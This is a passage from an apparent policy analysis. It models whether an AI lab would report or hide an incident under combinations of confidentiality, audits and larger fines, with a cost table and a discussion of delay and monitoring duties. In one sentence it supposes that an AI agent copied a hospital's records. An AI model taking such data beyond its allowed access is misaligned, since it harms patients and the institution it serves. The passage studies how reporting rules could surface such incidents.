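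A single federal report would save developers work and reach officials who can handle a national security threat. But the federal standard would be optional, and if it required developers to report more incidents than the states do, few would choose it unless it also offered a benefit such as protection from lawsuits.

### Combining the tools

None of these tools needs to close the $150 million gap on its own. The same lab would lose $200 million if its incident became public and another $50 million if people learned that it had hidden the incident. Outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the incident whatever the lab does.

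The state could make three changes. First, it could keep reports confidential. If outsiders haven't already found the incident, a confidential report would still have a one-in-eight chance of leaking, so the total chance of publicity would be 30% and a report would cost the lab $60 million on average. Second, the state could require audits with a one-in-four chance of finding a hidden incident that everyone else has missed, which would double the chance of discovery to 40%. Third, it could raise the maximum fine from $1 million to $100 million.

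| Tools in use | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine only | $200 million | $50.2 million | Hide |
| $100 million fine | $200 million | $70 million | Hide |
| Audits | $200 million | $100.4 million | Hide |
| Audits and $100 million fine | $200 million | $140 million | Hide |
| Confidentiality | $60 million | $50.2 million | Hide |
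| Confidentiality and $100 million fine | $60 million | $70 million | Report |
| Confidentiality and audits | $60 million | $100.4 million | Report |
| All three | $60 million | $140 million | Report |

Every combination that gets the lab to report includes confidentiality, because reporting harms the lab so much without it. With confidentiality and audits, the lab reports even though the fine is still only $1 million. In practice, the attorney general would have to sue to collect that fine, and the lawsuit would make the concealment public, which would hurt the lab far more than the fine.

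The result holds only if no victim needs a warning and no investor asks about the incident. If the lab has to tell a hospital that an agent copied its records, the report is less secret, and the cost of reporting rises back towards $200 million. The audits would also have to be much better at finding incidents than anything Illinois currently requires.

Confidentiality also reduces the incentive to delay. Waiting for the funding round to close cut the lab's loss from publicity from $200 million to $60 million, a saving of $140 million. If the chance of publicity is only 30%, and any leak comes soon after the report, the expected saving falls to $42 million. Moran's daily fines for a report 21 days late could also reach $42 million.

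The lab would still do slightly better by never looking for the incident. It would lose $40 million on average from discovery by outsiders, plus about $5 million from the chance that an auditor finds the incident and the lab's confidential report then leaks. That total of $45 million is $15 million less than the lab would lose by finding the incident and reporting it. Without confidentiality or audits, the gap was $160 million when the fine was large enough to force a report. A monitoring duty could close the smaller gap if auditors could reliably tell when a lab wasn't looking and the fine for not looking were somewhat more than $15 million.
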